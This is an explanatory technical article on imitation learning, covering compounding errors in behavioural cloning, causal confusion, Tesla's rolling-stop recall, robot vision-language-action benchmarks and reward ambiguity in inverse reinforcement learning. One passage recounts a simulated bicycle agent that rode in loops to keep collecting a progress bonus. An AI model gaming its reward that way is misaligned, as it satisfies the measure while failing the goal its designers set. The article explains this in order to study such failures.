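The length of the trip affects the bound on the shortfall only through R. If only arriving matters, R is the same for a long trip as for a short one. If every step can earn reward, R and the bound both grow in proportion to the length, not its square. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result because they take the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how many recordings it takes to make departures rare.

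In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking robot and a program playing the Atari game BeamRider did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs. Both copied a trained program rather than a person, though, and the theory's assumptions suit programs better. The theory assumes that the learner could in principle represent the expert's policy exactly, which is false if a driver responds to a siren and the car has only cameras. It also assumes that the expert is consistent. For an expert who varies, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the run's length when every step counts. They also showed that questioning the expert does not help in general, though it can in particular cases.

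Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous. A clone of a driver will never turn the wheel to exactly the same angle as the driver, whereas a clone of a chess player can choose the same move as the player. The driver's clone therefore differs at least slightly from the driver at every step, which makes a guarantee based on the chance of any difference worthless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for such systems, the clone's error when it acts can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimetre would grow to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

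This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, and with a smooth and perfectly consistent expert, because the learner doesn't know exactly how the vehicle responds. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of vehicles, each with its own expert, that the learner can't tell apart using only the recordings. Each expert's steering keeps its own vehicle steady but would make the other one unstable. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both vehicles but wouldn't copy the expert. Any attempt to copy the expert lets small errors grow in one of the two. The proof covers any method that works only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't try things out.

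However, the proof covers only clones whose action changes smoothly with the current situation, apart from random noise that is the same everywhere. Many robots now use *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before receiving new observations, or a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action. Both can fall outside the proof. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems, plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. But random commands eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the system was already stable.

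They designed that system to be hard, so a real car won't necessarily behave as badly. They also proved that plain cloning works well if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible situations. This helps explain why Pomerleau's shifted images were so effective, since they spread out recordings that had been bunched around the middle of the road.

### Braking because the brake light is on

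More varied recordings won't necessarily help a clone that has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imagined clones of the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the car brakes, so this clone never starts braking.

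An example with invented numbers shows why training favours the light. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is two of the minute's 600 images, so it is right 99.7% of the time. A rule based on pedestrians and traffic would be much harder to learn and would have to be extremely good to match that score.

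The usual check for a bad model, testing it on recordings set aside from training, would miss this because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. The problem appears only when the clone drives, because the light then depends on the clone's own actions and no longer shows when a human driver would brake. Extra information can therefore make driving worse if it gives the model a shortcut that, in the recordings, predicts the driver's braking better than the road does.

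De Haan and colleagues call the problem causal misidentification, and they reproduced it in five simple tasks: a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a number printed on the screen. Networks without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks given it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the other network but played worse.

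They also point to an experiment by Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's past positions along with the current view from above, and the other received only the current view. The results were:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
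| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted people more accurately but drove about half as far. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio means little. However, de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects in which adding history also made a clone worse.

### Learners that repeat themselves

Researchers call a clone a copycat if it mostly repeats its previous action. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver decides to stay stopped 299 times in a row, then pulls away. A copycat gets nearly all of these decisions right, but it stays stopped after the light turns green.

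The copycat and the brake-light clone use the same shortcut, since the dashboard light displays the previous action. The shortcut is harder to remove for the copycat. An engineer can cover the dashboard light, but the copycat can work out what the car was just doing from the motion of the scene in the last few seconds of video, and hiding those seconds would also hide how fast the other cars are moving.

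A partial remedy is to make the shortcut unreliable during training. Pomerleau used an early version of this in ALVINN. One of the network's inputs recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to report the same for the current image. The answer rarely changed between images, so the network could have copied the input to the output. Pomerleau gave that input random values early in training and supplied the true value only after the network had learned to use the picture. Bansal and others did something similar when training ChauffeurNet, a 2019 driving system, by randomly hiding inputs that might reveal past actions.

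### Testing a cue by changing it

Recordings alone generally can't show whether the dashboard light causes the braking or the braking causes the light, but an experiment can. Switching the light on by hand doesn't make the driver brake, while a pedestrian stepping into the road does. De Haan and colleagues developed a method that uses such interventions.

They first list the clone's input variables, each of which may or may not cause the expert's actions. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of variables in each training example and telling the network which ones are hidden. This gives them one policy for each possible set of causes.

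Then they test the theories in one of two ways. They can let the network act for an episode using one set of variables, record its total score, and repeat this with other sets. A simple regression estimates how much each variable helps or hurts. Because 30 variables allow more than a billion sets, later trials concentrate on those that look promising. Or they can find the situations where the candidate policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. In the driving example, that would include a pedestrian in the road with the brake light off.

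On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, testing by acting found the true causes within tens of episodes. A method that learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the robot. Questioning the expert also worked on both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger. To earn similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of questions for the car and tens of thousands for the robot. Hiding inputs at random, as in ChauffeurNet, helped on both tasks but less than the tests did.

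For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing a separate thing, such as the position of a paddle. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. Apart from that loss, testing by acting removed the whole penalty for seeing the previous action in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro. Asking the expert questions did not help in the games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

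The researchers tested the remedy only on these small tasks. A street scene is much harder to separate into variables, and when they deliberately mixed up the variables in the hill-climbing task, the results got worse. Testing by acting also needs a score, so somebody has to define good driving, which copying was supposed to avoid.

### Rolling through stop signs

So far, the standard for the clone has been the driver it copies. Foster and colleagues' guarantee, for example, limits how much worse the clone can be than that driver, even if the driver is bad. A clone of someone who always rolls through stop signs can meet the guarantee perfectly while breaking the law at every stop sign. DAgger wouldn't help, because its extra training data would come from the same driver.

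The best-known case of a car with this habit turns out not to be a case of copying. In January 2022 Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars in the United States that had the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), describes a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety.) The function worked only if:

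- the owner had enabled it in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a clear enough view;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any of these conditions was not met, the car came to a complete stop. A network trained on human driving would not produce a settings option and a fixed list of conditions like this. According to the filing, Tesla designed the function and introduced it in a software update in October 2020. Its engineers may well have copied human habits, but if so, they did it deliberately.

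Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to switch the function off in a software update. This was easy because the behaviour was a separate piece of software.

A learned habit is harder to remove than a hand-coded one. In 2024 Tesla released a version of its software in which a neural network trained on video clips replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving. Gammelli and colleagues describe a wider move in robotics towards such "end-to-end" designs, in which a single model turns camera images into actions. A system like this can learn to roll through stop signs without anyone deciding that it should. If the drivers in the training clips roll through nine times out of ten, a well-trained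 clone will do so about as often, and engineers will have no separate function they can switch off to stop it.

Habitual driving errors are harder to remove from training data than occasional ones. The person teaching Pomerleau's van sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, so Pomerleau regularly discarded a few training images at random to keep bad examples from piling up. This works when most of the examples are good. But if nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, complete stops are rare in the data, and developers have to search for them or record drivers who have been told to stop.

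### Traffic violations without an obvious cause

US regulators have continued to find violations in Tesla's software, but these are hard to trace to copying. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 cars whose software might, among other things, go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or disregard speed limits.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation that covers an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened it, lists 58 incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire, and 23 injuries. Most often, the car drove through a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In six of the red-light cases, the car crashed into other vehicles in the junction. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland.

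NHTSA gives no cause in the document. The cars probably didn't learn to drive into oncoming traffic from people, because few drivers do it deliberately. Some of the cars also stopped at the red light and then set off again, which is uncommon among drivers too. The repeated failures at one junction suggest that the cause is something about that place, such as a signal that the software misreads.

Speeding is different, because human drivers often do it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (October 2026) reported that US regulators were examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted limits near schools. The cars could have learned this from people, but they could also have missed the signs or had the wrong limit on their maps. Comparing the cars' speeds with those of human drivers on the same streets could help identify the cause.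 If the cars speed and slow down where people do, copying becomes the likelier explanation.

### Adding a reward to the copying

Developers can override a learned habit with a hand-written rule, such as one that forces a complete stop at every stop sign. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn more reward for good driving. This practice also helps with drift and wrong cues, because the system learns from the results of its own actions. A car that waits for its brake light before braking will hit something in the simulator and lose reward.

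Researchers have been combining imitation and reinforcement learning for some time. DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike, whether the learner brakes a little early or turns into oncoming traffic. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, developed a version that accounts for how bad the consequences of each action are, and extended the approach to reinforcement learning.

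Later work has measured the benefit for cars. Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, trained a policy to copy more than 100,000 miles of human city driving and added a simple reward for safety. Copying alone did well in easy situations that were common in the data, but adding the reward cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. A 2025 system called RAD learned first from human driving and then by trial and error in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. A continued penalty for departing from human driving kept its style natural. It collided about a third as often as systems trained only by copying. Both tests were run in simulation and measured failures such as collisions, so they don't show whether the cars also lost any bad habits.

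There is reason to doubt that they would. A common form of this training rewards the policy for good results and penalises it for moving away from the clone. For a single decision, the best compromise is

P(action) ∝ P_clone(action) × exp(reward / λ)

where P_clone is the probability that the clone would take the action, and λ sets how strongly the training holds the policy to the clone. Suppose the clone rolls through a stop sign 90% of the time, and the developers subtract 1 from the reward for each rolling stop. With λ at 0.5, the new policy still rolls 55% of the time. With λ at 0.2, that falls to 6%, but the policy is then freer to depart from human driving in every other respect too. And if the developers penalise only collisions, the figure stays close to 90%, since a car that rolls slowly through an empty junction hardly ever hits anything.

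## Robots moved to a new room, object or task

One Monday, a household robot records a woman watering the fern on her kitchen windowsill so that it can take over the job. She may water only on Mondays or on any day, only on that sill or anywhere in the house, and only the fern or any plant. The recording fits all eight possible rules, from "water the fern on the kitchen sill on Mondays" to "water any plant in the house on any day".

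If she waters the same fern on the same sill on Thursday, the four rules that require a Monday no longer fit, and four remain. Watching her water it every Monday for a year would eliminate none of the eight, because each of them predicts exactly what she did. Changing several details at once can eliminate more rules. If she waters a cactus in the bathroom on Thursday, only the broadest rule still fits. But if she walks past that cactus without watering it, only the broadest rule fails and seven remain, since the day, the place or the plant could be the reason she didn't water it.

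Real scenes have far more than three details, including the light, the colour of the worktop and the angle of the camera. If each of ten details may or may not matter, there are 1,024 possible rules. *Context transfer* means taking what a system learned from behaviour in one setting and using it at a different time, in a different place or with different objects. It fails when the system has learned a rule that fits every recording but not the new setting.

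### From pictures and words to movements

Much of current robotics relies on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognise many objects before it learns to handle them. People then steer a robot through chores by remote control, in some projects for 10,000 hours or more. For each moment, the developers record the images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the movements that the person commanded next. They then use behavioural cloning to train the model to predict those movements from the rest of the recorded data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence.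 The model predicts 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again.

The recordings often cover few settings. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that an operator typically repeats one task in one fixed scene.

### Changing one thing at a time

On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top chores, many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time. But the test uses the same tasks as the training data, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that it moves the objects too little for a person to notice. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and made larger changes, one kind at a time. Three of the models had these success rates:

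| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

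Some of these changes were large, such as moving the camera twice as far away, but a person steering the robot would probably cope with all of them. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped, because its view stays much the same when the main camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the main camera moved.

The layout scores combine two changes to the scene. Adding unfamiliar objects made little difference to π0, UniVLA and three other models, but moving the target object lowered their scores much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the target's usual position rather than what the object was.

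LIBERO-PRO tested that directly. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 could handle shifts of up to about 0.4 units. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot reached for its usual place and gripped the air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the dressing. These examples don't show how often the robot fails, but they are consistent with the collapse in the scores.

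Training didn't discourage this, because the bottle always stood in nearly the same spot. A robot that reached for that spot would match the operator's movements about as well as one that looked for the bottle.

### Succeeding without the instruction

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes did. To check whether the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the original object.

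Lian and colleagues trained and tested a model without instructions. On 24 simulated tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. With 50 attempts per task, a gap that small could be due to chance.

The model could manage without instructions because the scene gave the task away. If every training scene with a can and an open drawer comes with the instruction to put the can in the drawer, the instruction adds nothing to the picture. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

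P(action | image, instruction) = P(action | image) × P(instruction | image, action) / P(instruction | image)

If the image alone determines the instruction, the last two terms both equal 1, which leaves P(action | image). The best copy of the operator then doesn't need the instruction. But if half the recordings of a scene come with the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer" and the other half with "put the bowl on the stove", the instruction affects the prediction. For a movement that only makes sense on the way to the drawer, the fraction is 1 / 0.5 = 2 when the instruction mentions the drawer and 0 when it mentions the stove. The model then has to use the instruction to predict the operator's actions well.

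The results on LIBERO support this. In three of its four groups of tasks, each scene goes with a single task, and a model without instructions succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, where one scene serves several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, while the same kind of model with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time. So these models can follow instructions, but whether they do depends largely on whether the training data ever made it necessary.

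Like the cloned driver's reliance on the brake light, this shortcut fails when the setting changes. Lian and colleagues trained another model on recordings from varied real scenes without giving it instructions. It fitted the recordings reasonably well but almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different.

They mainly advise recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible. With the fern and a cactus side by side on the sill, an operator could water whichever one the instruction named. For data that already exists, they propose a training method that learns what the robot would do if it had only the image, and adds a reward when the instruction can be inferred from the planned action. On a real robot arm, this raised success at picking up a block of an unfamiliar colour from 2 attempts in 30 to 9 in 30. With four kinds of vegetable that were all in the training data, success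 rose from 59% to 81%.

### The Imitator Game

An instruction specifies at least part of what matters. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the robot a video of a person doing a task, and the robot has to achieve the same purpose with whatever is in front of it. The idea comes from research on children's imitation, including a study in which 18-month-olds did what an adult had intended to do. Four of the nine models tested can't process video, so they received a detailed written description.

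The game has four levels. As the level rises, the robot's scene differs more from the one in the video and less of the demonstration can be copied. The last column shows how often four models succeeded on real robots, on average, after further training with ten demonstrations of each new task:

| Level | The robot's scene | If the person steeped a tea bag | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects, same places | The same tea bag in the same place | 42% |
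| L1 | Same objects, moved | The tea bag in a different place | 42% |
| L2 | Different objects of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | 39% |
| L3 | Objects that work differently | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | 29% |

People who weren't told the level judged these attempts by watching the original video beside two attempts by unnamed models. They marked each attempt as a success, partial success or failure, and scored its imitation of the person from 0 to 10.

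Zhou and colleagues identify L3 as the decisive barrier, but their evidence comes largely from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% at L2 to 29% at L3. The other three models averaged 33% at L2 and 29% at L3. L3 is clearly hard, but only XSkill did well enough at the easier levels for its score to drop sharply.

New tasks were a bigger problem for the models. After watching a person do a new task once, with no robot demonstrations of it, the best model in simulation succeeded 13% of the time and the best on real robots 29% of the time. On tasks from the training data, the best scores were 81% in simulation and 63% on real robots.

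Scoring at the higher levels also assumes an answer to the question that came up with the fern. At L3, a robot that makes matcha counts as having understood the person who made tea. That is reasonable if the person wanted a hot drink, but someone who dislikes matcha would rather the robot had stopped and asked. The benchmark measures whether a robot can substitute one object for another, but doesn't establish when a substitution is appropriate.

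### More homes and more objects

If robots fail in new settings because their training data covers too narrow a range, more varied data should help. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a new pose.

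Other models have since overcome different weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 96.2% from new starting poses and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but only 60.9% after camera moves and 58.4% with new layouts. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. It reached 82.1% with new layouts and 69.7% after camera moves, but 66.0% from new starting poses. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a separate planner to interpret the instruction, so rewording did not lower its success rate. New lighting lowered the rate by 1.6 points, but moving the camera cut it to 9.8%. Each of these changes is now handled fairly well by at least one model, but none of these models handles them all.

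Tests in real homes are more encouraging. For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, and added data from other robots and the web. In three homes that were not in the data, the robots consistently put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer.

The company also tested how much the number of homes matters. It trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, while keeping the number of different examples the same, so any gain came from variety and not from more data. Performance in mock homes that the models had never seen generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes, so moving to a new home barely hurt performance, at least on these chores. Models trained only on the mobile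 robots' recordings, without the other data, did much worse.

Each new home changes the room, the furniture and the objects together. Few rules that depend on the details of one kitchen work across a hundred kitchens.

Its successor, π0.7, also follows instructions that contradict its training data. In the recordings, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled because they repeated the usual pattern, while π0.7 did much better. The recordings also only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. To move it the other way, π0.7 needed a second model that generated pictures of the intended result.

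Ai and colleagues also tested variety by removing a fifth of the robot data before training. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The researchers say that with this much data, they can't always tell whether a task is new. Some of the successes in that 60% to 80% may therefore come from similar tasks in the recordings.

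### Learning from clumsy demonstrators

Collecting more data usually means accepting worse demonstrations. Operators drop things, hesitate and fold shirts badly, and a robot trained simply to copy them learns to do the same. Developers have often discarded the poor recordings, but this also removes useful variety.

Physical Intelligence keeps flawed recordings in its training data but labels them. For its model π0.7, people scored recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the stretches that contained mistakes, and the developers added how long each attempt took. The model learns to predict movements given these labels. When the robot is in use, the developers set the quality to 5 and the mistakes to none, and ask for a speed faster than most of the recordings.

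To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted recordings of laundry folding by speed and quality. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make the models trained without them worse.

Kadam and Parsa describe a related method called RECAP, which scores each action by how much better it turned out than expected. It learns from people's demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections. On the hardest of three jobs (folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes), it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

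Both methods improve on the demonstrators because they add information about which behaviour was good. People supply much of this information by marking mistakes or stepping in to correct the robot. The people marking mistakes would not flag a habit they share, such as always rinsing dishes before putting them in the dishwasher.

An operator may also do a task awkwardly because the robot can't do it a better way. To put a shirt in a bag with a small two-armed robot, operators held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other. When π0.7 controlled a larger robot with only one arm, it used that arm's greater reach to place the shirt in the bag directly. π0.7 also folded shirts on a large two-armed robot, although it had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. It gripped the cloth from above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had tilted the gripper. It succeeded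 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. In both cases the model achieved the demonstrated result by a different method, which psychologists would call emulation.

### Working out what the demonstrator meant

Collecting recordings from a hundred homes is a lot of work for someone who only wants a robot to water their plants. Another approach is to build in assumptions about which details matter, so that one demonstration is enough.

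*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) splits each task in two. The robot first moves its gripper to the same position relative to the object as in the demonstration, by whatever path is convenient. Then it replays the recorded movement exactly. This assumes that the robot needs to copy the movement around the object, but not the object's place in the room. With three demonstrations per task, the method outperformed behavioural cloning and every other alternative tested, each of which had 50. The researchers also used it to teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks from one demonstration each, which took less than 24 hours of a person's time.

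When the robot encounters an unfamiliar object, it finds the most similar demonstration and treats the new object as if it were the old one. This works for mugs with slightly different handles, but less well if the new object needs a different movement. The researchers expect cloning to overtake their method given enough demonstrations, because cloning was still improving quickly at 50 demonstrations per task while their method was levelling off.

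*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) leaves more of the question open. The robot watches one to three demonstrations, and a vision-language model writes short programs that each describe a possible intention, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner estimates how sensible the person's behaviour would have been under each intention. It uses Boltzmann rationality, so a slightly clumsy movement counts only slightly against an intention. The system then uses Bayes' rule to combine these scores with a judgement of how likely each intention was beforehand. The vision-language model uses the results to propose better programs, and the process repeats. The robot applies the best-scoring program to its own scene and plans its own movements.

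Suppose somebody puts three utensils in a pot, smallest first. If they didn't care about the order, each of the six possible orders would be equally likely, so the chance of this one would be 1/6. If they wanted size order, the chance would be close to 1. One demonstration therefore favours "in size order" by about 6 to 1, and three favour it by about 216 to 1. Repetition helps here because the person could have chosen a different order each time. A year of recordings of the fern being watered doesn't help if the robot only records on Mondays in the kitchen, because the recordings could not have shown anything else. All eight rules then explain them equally well, and the system has to choose using its initial judgement of what people are likely to want. Zandonati and colleagues rely on a vision-language model's common sense for this. The model may well predict that plants need water on other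 days too, but a prediction based on people in general can be wrong about this owner.

In new scenes with different layouts and objects, the method succeeded more often than systems that also planned with a vision-language model but did not score intentions this way. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. However, the method depends on a planner that can already carry out the steps. This planner can only pick things up, move them and put them down, so the robot could carry the watering can to the fern but couldn't pour.

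## A goal inferred in one maze and used in another

When a demonstration fitted several intentions, Zandonati and colleagues' robot chose between them partly by using a vision-language model's common-sense knowledge. Most inverse reinforcement learning has no such help, but researchers still expect an inferred goal to work better in new settings than copied behaviour. The fairest test of this uses a rational demonstrator, who either always takes the best action or makes random errors that follow the Boltzmann formula. Even with such a demonstrator, an inferred goal can fail in a new setting, and sometimes it does worse than copied behaviour.

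The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in the 1970s. He argued that when a government changes its policy, people change how they make decisions, so patterns fitted to their old behaviour stop holding. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly argue that a system needs a person's actual reward function, not just one that fits their observed behaviour, to predict what they would do elsewhere.

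### Many rewards for one route

The simplest reward function that fits is zero for everything. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every behaviour is optimal, including the one in the recordings. Ng and Russell saw this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. They could exclude zero by requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online guide to their paper, notes that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still fit. The Boltzmann formula handles zero better, because a Boltzmann-rational person who wanted nothing would act at random.

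Some of the remaining ambiguity is only about units. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that always takes the best action behaves the same whether four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

A more troublesome kind came out of work on bonuses. Engineers often add small rewards for progress to help a program learn faster, and these can backfire. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. They have the form

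bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

A state is a situation, such as standing at a particular junction. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Adding such a bonus never changes the best policy. Any other bonus might change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment or has only changed the units.

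Suppose a walker stands at a junction in a small maze. A left turn leads to a corridor and then to an exit worth 10, where the walk ends. A right turn leads into a dead end and back to the junction. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 for the corridor and 0 for the junction and the exit.

| Step | True reward | Bonus | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction: turn left, reach the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
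| Junction: turn right, return to the junction | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Corridor: walk on, reach the exit | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Corridor: turn back, reach the junction | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Walking to the exit is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 with the reshaped one. Going into the corridor and back out earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the walker gains nothing by walking in circles. The better action also beats the worse one by the same margin under both rewards, so even the walker's random errors would be equally frequent.

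Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom this leaves for a Boltzmann-rational agent. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there. For any set of values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, a reward function consists of 245 numbers. The behaviour determines only 196 independent quantities, because the five action probabilities for each square must add up to 1. This leaves 49 free choices, one for the value of each square.

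Setting all the values to zero gives a revealing special case:

reward = (1/β) × log π(action | state)

If the walker turns left 95% of the time and β is 1, this reward is about −0.05 for turning left and −3 for turning right. The reward is higher for whatever the walker usually does, so a system that plans with it just copies the walker.

### When the wall moves

The ambiguity doesn't matter in the original maze, since all these rewards lead to the same behaviour. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), this is why many early researchers could ignore the ambiguity, which became a problem when others tried to reuse a reward in a new environment.

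Suppose somebody moves a wall so that the corridor is now on the right and the dead end is on the left. A system that stored the reshaped rewards by action still gets 4.5 for turning left at the junction. If it keeps returning to the junction and turning left forever, it gets 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45. Turning right and walking on to the exit is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. So the system keeps walking into the dead end, although under the true reward the dead end is worth nothing on its own and the exit is still worth 9.

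The bonus would now correctly favour turning right if the system had stored the 4.5 as a reward for getting from the junction to the corridor. But in the old maze, turning left and reaching the corridor always happened together, so the recordings could not show which one the walker valued.

### Rewards for places instead of actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by letting the reward depend only on the state. A reward of that kind can make the exit attractive, but it can't pay for turning left. Their method, AIRL, works in a loop:

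1. The system's current policy attempts the task in the training environment.
2. A classifier learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's.
3. The policy trains to produce steps that the classifier labels as the expert's.
4. The loop repeats, ideally until the classifier can do no better than guess.

The classifier scores each step with

f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

and puts the probability that the step came from the expert at exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(action | state)), where π is the system's current policy. The function g is the inferred reward, while h has the form of a shaping bonus and is there to absorb any shaping. In the walker's maze, the corridor is attractive only because of what lies beyond it, so its appeal should end up in h. After training, the researchers discard h and train a new policy in the new environment using g alone. If every action has a certain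 outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, they prove that g matches the true reward apart from an added constant.

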